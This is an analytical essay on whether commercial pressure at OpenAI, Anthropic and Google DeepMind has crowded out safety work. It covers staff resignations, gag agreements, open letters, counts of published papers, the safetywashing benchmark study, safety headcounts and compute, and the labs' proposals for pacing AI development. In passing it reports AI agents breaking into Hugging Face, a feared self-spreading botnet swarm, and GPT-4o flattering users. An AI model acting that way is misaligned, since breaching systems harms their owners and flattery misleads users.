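Most of OpenAI's staff did not see the directors as defenders of the mission. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in Altman's removal. The signers' motives were probably mixed.

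### Jan Leike's complaint about computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research.

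The remark about shiny products is a judgement, though from someone well placed to make it. The complaint about computing power is easier to check. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had never given the team its 20% and that it had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

OpenAI could have given the team very little computing power for a year without clearly breaking its promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It then had to give the team 20 units by July 2027, but could have supplied one in the first year and 19 later. If OpenAI's total grew to 1,000 units in the meantime, the team's 20 units would have been 2% of the total, which is not what most readers would expect from a promise of a fifth.

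Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said the company was committed to doing it. He and Brockman followed with a longer defence of their safety record. Neither statement gave figures for the team's computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team, and within two weeks Leike had joined Anthropic to lead similar work. Anthropic stood to benefit from criticism of OpenAI, but Leike could have moved there quietly, and Altman's reply conceded more than companies usually concede to a critic.

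### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

In May 2024, the same week Leike spoke, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticizing the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. These terms explained why so few others had spoken.

Altman said that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. The documents prove that the policy existed, though not that Altman had read the clause. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Former employees' silence before then is very weak evidence that they were content.

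Anthropic had also used such terms. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a hostile post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that the company hid non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after the criticism of OpenAI. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some agreements had contained these clauses, and said that signers were free to disclose them and that earlier wording had been unclear. The post calls the claim of unclear wording a lie, citing former employees who say the clauses were explicit.

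Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who left in April 2024, was one of the few who refused to sign. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and he expected his refusal to cost him about $1.7 million in shares, most of his family's wealth. That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though he could still be wrong about the company.

He also told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 before the joint safety panel had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then admitted it. The lapse was more Microsoft's than OpenAI's, but it is a confirmed case of a company putting a model into a product before the required safety review.

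Kokotajlo's views have since hardened. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), he said he doesn't believe companies can scale up AI safely, and that people who work on scaling "are doing something wrong." He wants the leading companies to stop using their computing power to improve models. He also said that lab staff still invite him to give talks, and that they continually discuss questions like "Are we the good guys?" among themselves. His account of these discussions is one person's impression, and staff who invite a critic to speak are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues.

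### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026, in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," and that neither was acting responsibly. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

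Coxon said that OpenAI staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilization, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but raced anyway, on the theory that any rival who got there first would be less responsible (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He didn't call either company's safety work fake. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, his complaint is that the work is inadequate to the pressure on it and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

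Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence of what commercial pressure has already done at Anthropic than the headlines suggested. He had been there for four months. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets, as Gizmodo pointed out. His testimony is mostly a prediction, similar to the predictions from the models of competition.

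He had little to gain from making it. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might profit if Anthropic did badly, but he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that neither company replied immediately. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension." On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

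Two Anthropic team leaders did respond. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

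These replies are better evidence than the resignation. Hubinger and Marks know far more about Anthropic's safety work than someone who worked there for four months could, and they wrote while the company was preparing to sell shares. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that the controversy could complicate the listing. A company gains nothing obvious when its alignment lead admits that it has no plan to control dangerous capabilities, though a wish for publicity might explain boasting about them.

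Other recent departures are harder to use as evidence. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic earlier in 2026, wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, but Gizmodo complained that he did not name them. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, was much clearer in a February piece for The New York Times. She wrote that advertising based on what people confide to ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand or prevent, and that OpenAI's principles about engagement might already be eroding. But she warned about incentives and did not describe a decision she had seen.

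### Letters signed by employees

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. They wanted labs to drop non-disparagement terms, create an anonymous channel for reporting risks, tolerate open criticism, and promise not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. That September, William Saunders, who had signed the letter, told a US Senate subcommittee that there were long periods when hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed its controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

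The letters of 2026 had many more signatories. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided," which urged their companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). They accused the government of playing on each company's fear that the others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). OpenAI soon signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Altman said the agreement respected both limits.

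"Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28, about two weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they did not ask any company to slow down now.

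This letter had management's support. Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Employees therefore risked little with their current employers by signing. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved that day. Nearly a quarter evidently saw some risk in signing, perhaps from future employers or the public.

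In the Pentagon letter, the signers asked their employers to turn down a customer, which conflicted more directly with revenue. This makes the letter better evidence that lab staff will oppose a sale on principle, though hundreds of people are a small minority at a company as large as Google.

### How far to trust the people who speak

Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable safety-related resignation or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023. That count doesn't measure how common safety worries are within the labs. If five of a lab's 1,000 employees resigned in public protest, there could be 50 employees with serious worries, a tenth of whom resigned in protest, or 500, a hundredth of whom did. People who leave in protest are also the most likely to interpret an ambiguous decision unfavorably.

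Employees who stay have the opposite bias. They own shares that will be worth a lot if the company does well, they like their colleagues, and anyone who thought the work was indefensible has probably left. Equity can also keep employees quiet without any contract, because a researcher who expects to sell shares next spring has a reason not to say anything alarming before then.

A confidential survey of everyone at the labs would avoid most of these problems, but nobody seems to have published a representative one. AI Impacts, a research group, came closest in 2022 with a survey of people who had published at major machine learning conferences. The typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the wording included losing control of advanced systems. Many respondents did not work at a frontier lab, only about one in six of those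 invited replied, and the questions were about danger, not whether sales were crowding out safety.

With so much bias on both sides, specific allegations that someone else can confirm deserve the most weight.

| Allegation | Who made it, and how | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI could cancel the shares of leavers who wouldn't sign | Former staff, through the press | Vox published the documents |
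| Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 before the safety panel approved it | Kokotajlo, to a newspaper | Microsoft admitted it |
| The founders planned a for-profit company by 2017 | Both sides, in court | Emails and Brockman's notes |
| Anthropic concealed its non-disparagement terms | Former staff, through a forum post | Anthropic admitted the terms but blamed unclear wording |
| Altman misled the board about safety reviews | Toner, on a podcast, and press reports | OpenAI has not published the full investigation |
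| OpenAI starved its superalignment team of computing | Leike, in a signed post | Unnamed sources agree, but there are no public records |
| OpenAI's engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Saunders, to the Senate | His word |
| Racing will make Anthropic cut corners | Coxon, in signed posts and interviews | Colleagues confirm the pressure, but he reports no lapse |

Most of the confirmed allegations concern contracts and legal structure, which leave documents that can leak or turn up in a lawsuit. The exception is Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which the company itself admitted. Leike's complaint bears most directly on whether products displaced safety work. It should also be among the easiest to settle, since OpenAI must know how many chips it gave his team each month.

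## What the labs choose to study and publish

Several people have tried to work out the labs' priorities by counting research papers, which outsiders can do even though they can't check Jan Leike's complaint about computing power.

### What company researchers write about

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and sorted them in four steps.

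1. They searched titles and abstracts for 23 terms, such as "safety", "bias" and "robustness". About half the papers contained at least one.
2. An OpenAI model checked whether each of these papers really concerned safety or reliability, which left 1,178.
3. The model put each paper in one of eight categories, including alignment, testing, ethics and bias, and risks after deployment.
4. The researchers divided the credit by author. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper.

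The companies' safety papers increasingly concerned alignment and testing, mostly on models not yet in use. Academics came to do almost all the research on ethics and bias. Throughout, the companies gave little attention to risks after deployment, and only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering.

The study's best-known figure is that only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes uses and harms, such as medicine, persuasion and business liability. That is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not of their safety research. It comes from a separate keyword search, which found 67 of 1,527 corporate papers and 217 of 3,578 academic ones, or 6%. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers than universities did to safety and reliability overall, 16% compared with 12%.

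The table converts the counts for each subject into papers per 1,000.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behavior | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 3 | 4 |
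| Copyright and data licensing | 1 | 1 |

### Does commerce explain the gap?

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publish findings that might frighten customers or help someone sue. The table gives this mixed support. Companies wrote about errors at twice the universities' rate, as one would expect if they study what customers complain about. But if companies were avoiding damaging topics, they should publish especially little on persuasion and sycophancy, and the two groups published on those at about the same rate. That comparison rests on only about six corporate papers and 16 academic ones, so a few more on either side would change it.

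Universities and companies may neglect the same subject for different reasons, so the universities' low figure doesn't rule out that the companies are avoiding it deliberately. Academics studying whether a chatbot makes people dependent can't see its conversations, while the company can see them but may prefer not to publish what it finds. The wider gap in medicine may have more to do with the universities, some of which run hospitals, than with the companies.

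Strauss and colleagues also blame "x-risk" ideology, their term for the belief that the main danger lies in the model itself and in unlikely but catastrophic futures. If they are right, some of the neglect of everyday harms comes from sincere worry about bigger ones rather than from safetywashing, though it would still serve users badly.

The count also leaves out system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, where OpenAI disclosed its declining scores on emotional reliance. Nor can it include unpublished studies. OpenAI was running A/B tests on real users before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but the public learned about them only because the update went wrong. A low count of papers is therefore poor evidence that companies don't study their products, though it is better evidence for the paper's main recommendation, which is to give outside researchers access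 to deployment data.

### What has come out since

The data end in March 2025, and OpenAI has since published much more about real use, including estimates of users in distress and simulations based on 1.3 million conversations. In its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company also listed a study that looks for unknown kinds of misalignment in real-world use and an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. It now tests new models for mental health risks with conversations that adapt to the model's replies. That test takes place before release, but it concerns a harm that Strauss and colleagues said companies were ignoring.

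Anthropic's Clio tool analyzes conversations with Claude while protecting users' privacy. Strauss and colleagues object that it covers only people who use Anthropic's own app, not businesses that use the model through the API. This is a large omission because businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

Nobody seems to have used newer data to repeat the comparison of companies and universities. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers far more papers, 69,290 from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025, but it tracks safety and ethics research by conference and year, so it doesn't separate the labs' papers from everyone else's.

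*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a January blog post, compares the labs using a smaller count of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. A Google model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but falling steadily at Anthropic, which surprised the blogger. Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams write more. The blogger also admits that a post on a company's front page is very different from an entry in an index of papers.

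A commenter on the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* raised a more serious problem, which is that frontier labs rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models, but many still publish commercially useful safety work. Suppose a lab completes 30 safety projects and 70 capability projects, and publishes 20 of each. Safety is 30% of its research but 50% of its publications. If the lab instead published only 5 of the capability projects, safety would be 80% of its publications, with no additional safety research.

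### Papers held back for competitive reasons

Google DeepMind has reportedly become more secretive about its research. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that the lab had tightened its vetting of papers and placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers. One researcher could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers today, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it. A former researcher told the newspaper that the company now "cares more about product", as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

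According to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that the rules let researchers know early what they can publish, which avoids wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. In data from Strauss and colleagues, DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, but Microsoft and three of the six universities also published noticeably less, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is that DeepMind's researchers were busy with Gemini. Fortune (2026) quoted a complaint that people who had joined what they thought was a research lab "were asked to build products for Google."

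Secrecy about a model's faults is much harder to defend than secrecy about how to build stronger models, which may even be good for safety because it gives careless competitors less to copy. Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). Neither kind of paper would help a rival build a better model. DeepMind could have withheld the first kind to avoid embarrassing Google. Its motive for withholding the second is less obvious, since those papers would embarrass a competitor, though it may have feared that OpenAI would respond with similar work on Google's models.

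### When a more capable model passes for a safer one

Even a published safety result can mislead if its score would have improved without any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this could happen. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. To do this, they took the models' results on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put them on a common scale, and found the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether ranking the models by capability gave the same order as ranking them by a safety test, using the Spearman correlation:

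ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite ones give −100%. If a safety test ranks four models in the same order as capability except that the middle two change places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 80%.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
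| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harming others in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

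For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. TruthfulQA was therefore about as closely correlated with general capability as those two sections are with each other. Researchers had used QuALITY, a less obvious safety test, to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves.

If a lab trains a larger model on more data, the model knows more facts and so scores higher on both exams and TruthfulQA. The lab can then accurately report that its model has become more truthful, even if nobody there did any safety research. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind did something similar when it reported results from the easier half of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure. The test's creators had included those questions only as a check on the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues call this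 a mistake, and their method can't show whether anyone meant to mislead.

A property that correlates strongly with capability can still be valuable. A chatbot that makes fewer medical mistakes, for example, is safer for patients, whatever the cause. But customers already pay for such improvements, so a lab deserves little extra credit for them, and they are weak evidence that safety needs the lab's special attention. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a test is good. And because the study compared models from different developers, it can't rule out that a particular technique raised a score more than capability alone would have.

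The exact figures are out of date, since the models are from 2024 or earlier. The negative result for sycophancy has held up best. It suggested that ordinary progress would not fix flattery and might make it worse, and nine months later OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o. That episode doesn't quite confirm the result, because the cause was a change in training rewards, not a more capable model. OpenAI promised sycophancy tests afterward, and it has also begun to report "monitorability", or how well an observer can detect misbehavior from a model's written reasoning.

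These tests measure what a model tends to do. In the 2024 data, their scores were less closely correlated with capability than scores on tests of what a model knows. But Ren and colleagues warned against relying on that distinction, and asked developers to measure and publish each test's correlation with capability. The Future of Life Institute still uses four sets of benchmarks in its 2026 grades, including one from the Center for AI Safety.

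### How many people work on safety

In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, worked full-time on safety, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Olson thought the investment looked "like a rounding error" beside the money spent on making models more powerful (Olson 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). Mentat objects that the count leaves "safety" undefined.

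The share of a lab's staff who work on safety depends heavily on how safety work is defined. A hypothetical lab of 5,000 people might have 150 alignment researchers, 250 people who detect abuse by customers and 200 who protect the model from thieves. Its safety share is 3% if only the alignment researchers count, 8% if the people who detect abuse are included, and 12% if all three groups are.

The Future of Life Institute asked the companies to report the number of technical staff on each safety team and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. The companies described the work differently in their answers.

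- OpenAI listed eight areas, including dangerous-capability tests, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and the automation of alignment research. It gave no numbers.
- Anthropic named alignment science, interpretability, a "frontier red team" that probes models for dangerous abilities, and safeguards, "and more". It gave no numbers either.
- Google DeepMind has no answer in the published table. The closest thing to a definition is the list of dangers in its safety framework.
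- Meta named its teams without numbers.
- Z.ai, a Chinese lab, reported more than ten people, all working on product safety such as blocking attempts to get around a model's rules.

The largest labs won't supply the figure that would confirm or refute Olson's estimate. They may have innocent reasons, since people move between teams and many engineers work on safety part of the time. But a company that tells investors its focus on safety attracts customers could presumably count the people who work on safety.

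Research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind, Fortune reported. At Anthropic's rate, a safety team that doubled every year would still shrink by about a fifth annually as a share of technical staff. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. This is good evidence of productization, but it doesn't show that anyone cut safety research to pay for it.

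### How much computing goes to safety

The labs disclose even less about computing power. OpenAI's promise of 20% for superalignment is the best-known target. In 2024, a group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's prospectus describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use, without listing a separate share for safety.

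Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a lab that gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. The 5% is an assumption and does not measure any lab's actual allocation. In a scenario where the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, raising the safety share to about 15% by taking computing from customers lowers that chance to 58%. Using more of the extra computing early, while models are still relatively weak, lowers it to about 51%.

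Gan also asked whether the extra computing should come from customers or from capability research, and compared the two by how much service customers would lose. The answer depends partly on how a lab divides its computing now. In its 2026 accounts, one frontier lab reported that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With that split, customers in Gan's model lose less service if the computing comes from capability research, even though slowing that research would delay better models.

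Safety researchers at such a lab therefore compete for chips mainly with colleagues who are training the next model, and less with users of the current one. Those colleagues are also working on future products, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models. An outsider would have trouble separating safety research from capability research, because legitimate safety research can also make a model more capable, as when OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember its instructions.

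## Calls for limits from companies that keep selling

In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits on how fast their industry builds stronger models, while both companies kept selling their existing models. How much a company gives up by making such a request depends on whether the limit applies to it now or only after rivals or lawmakers act, and whether the limit covers training, internal deployment or sales.

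### Amodei's two essays

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the agents that broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps.

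1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because the law may forbid some of these agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

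Only the first step bound Anthropic, and it lets outsiders watch the company's training but does not slow that training. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and said that coordinated pacing would give the labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

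This time Anthropic also restricted itself. Newsletter writer Michael Parekh reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

How much a wait slows a lab depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one. In a wait of w days, the lab does work that the new model would have finished in w/r days, so the wait costs it

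w(1 − 1/r) days.

If r is 1.5, an invented figure, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by less than five days, and a 90-day wait would delay it by 30. As r grows, the delay approaches the full length of the wait. This is good design, because the rule slows Anthropic little while AI is only a modest help to researchers and most in the runaway case that Amodei fears. But in that case the length of the wait matters a great deal. If each model could build its successor almost at once, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six.

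Anthropic can fairly argue that a lab waiting 90 days alone would fall behind less careful rivals. The gap between the two numbers roughly shows how much caution Anthropic is willing to exercise on its own.

The pretraining delay probably costs more than the 14-day wait. It may overlap with the delay of more than a month that Anthropic attributes in its prospectus to protecting its model weights. If so, the company had a commercial reason for part of the pretraining delay.

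### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. They want the labs to agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

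Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that exceeded it. They argued that the rules have to be shared so that cautious labs aren't left behind, but for now the proposal binds nobody, including OpenAI.

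They did suggest a measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it as a yardstick a week earlier. Researchers usually report its logarithm, known as the loss (L). If the logarithm is the natural one, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token is

p = e^(−L).

OpenAI tests its models on private internal code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. By the formula, p rose from 37% to 47%. This seemingly small improvement in prediction separated an early chatbot from a system that could do new mathematics, which helps explain why Pachocki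 takes the loss figure seriously.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, something labs rarely do. But each lab measures loss on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable across labs. A lab with tidier, more predictable code will report a lower loss for an equally good model.

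Kaplan's more serious objection is that loss measures only pretraining. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904. But GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5, because OpenAI gave o1 much more reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would apply equally to both models. Labs that reached the limit would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

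This technical argument is useful, and the two companies are at least exchanging real data. But they can't agree on a limit until they agree on a measure, and each can keep training in the meantime.

### What the proposals would restrict

| Proposal | Does it bind anyone now? | What it still needs | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, by its own promise | A law to cover rivals | Nothing directly, though evaluators can watch training and internal use |
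| 14-day wait | Anthropic, by its own promise | Nothing | Internal use of a new model to build the next |
| Six-week delay | Anthropic, for one model | Nothing | Training |
| 60- to 90-day wait | No | A law | The same internal use |
| Risk assessments, tests and audits | Partly, under state laws such as SB 53 | A federal law | Mainly release, which a bad result could delay |
| Amodei's limits on the pace of progress | No | Rivals and government support | Development of stronger models |
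| OpenAI's capability limits | No | Agreement among rivals | Development of stronger models |

None of these measures would take an existing product off the market, but that is only weak evidence that the companies are protecting their revenue, as a critic would argue. A company worried mainly about recursive self-improvement would also concentrate on training and internal use, where the danger arises. The column on what binds now is more informative, because it shows that Anthropic has accepted some small burdens without waiting for anyone, whereas OpenAI's proposal requires nothing until others agree. OpenAI can point to its pause in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

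### The charge of self-interest

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, noted that Amodei's concern about the pace of AI did not delay Anthropic's share offering, which took place between his two essays. If the next year is as dangerous as Amodei says, that was a strange time to take on thousands of new owners who want growth.

Karpf's point is fair but doesn't settle much, because someone who believed that a careful lab must stay at the frontier would want the money as badly as someone who wanted only to get rich. Postponing the sale also would not have made any model safer by itself. It would have been more telling if Anthropic had told investors to expect slower growth because of the limits Amodei was asking for.

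Investors don't seem to have minded the proposals. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the second essay. Investors may have thought that the 14-day wait would cost Anthropic little, or that a law would slow its competitors too, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

Anthropic's defenders reply that asking for rules has made the company powerful enemies. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A federal court later found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, but that dispute began over military contract terms, so it is better evidence of the risks of defying the administration than of the risks of asking for regulation. Legislators have faced retaliation too. Leading the Future, a political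 group funded by AI investors and executives, announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

This reply works better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Brockman, who co-signed the November call for limits, funds Leading the Future. Fortune (2026) reported in April that he was the group's biggest donor and that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was considered a force behind it. Brockman may have changed his mind since then. If so, the obvious way to show it would be to fund candidates who would turn his proposal into law.

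### Would the rules protect the large labs?

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Sacks thought Anthropic was attempting it, and the Trump administration made a similar accusation when it called the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging". The worry is greatest for open-weight models, which are often much cheaper to use. A safety rule can hurt their developers.

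One is cost. If evaluators and audits cost a company a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be about 0.015% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million.

Some rules are also almost impossible for an open-weight developer to follow. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If "monitoring" came to include use after release, a developer that had published its weights could not comply, and the rule would favor companies that sell access, even if that was not the intent. OpenAI has also written that open models will increasingly approach the frontier and become widely available, which gives lawmakers a reason to cover them.

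Other parts of the proposals don't fit the accusation well. A cap on capability restrains the leaders first and gives everyone behind them time to catch up. According to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company seeking a monopoly would more likely ask for a single national rule and protection from lawsuits. Amodei's version of liability is not especially harsh, though, because it applies when a company fails to take reasonable care, and a large lab with a well-documented safety program could often argue that it had taken such care.

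The accusation is most plausible for export controls. In the same essay, Amodei supported three bills aimed at restraining China's AI development, and he wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so a shortage of chips would weaken some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. His stated reason, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, would justify the same policy, so his support for the controls is little evidence of whether safety or profit matters more to him.

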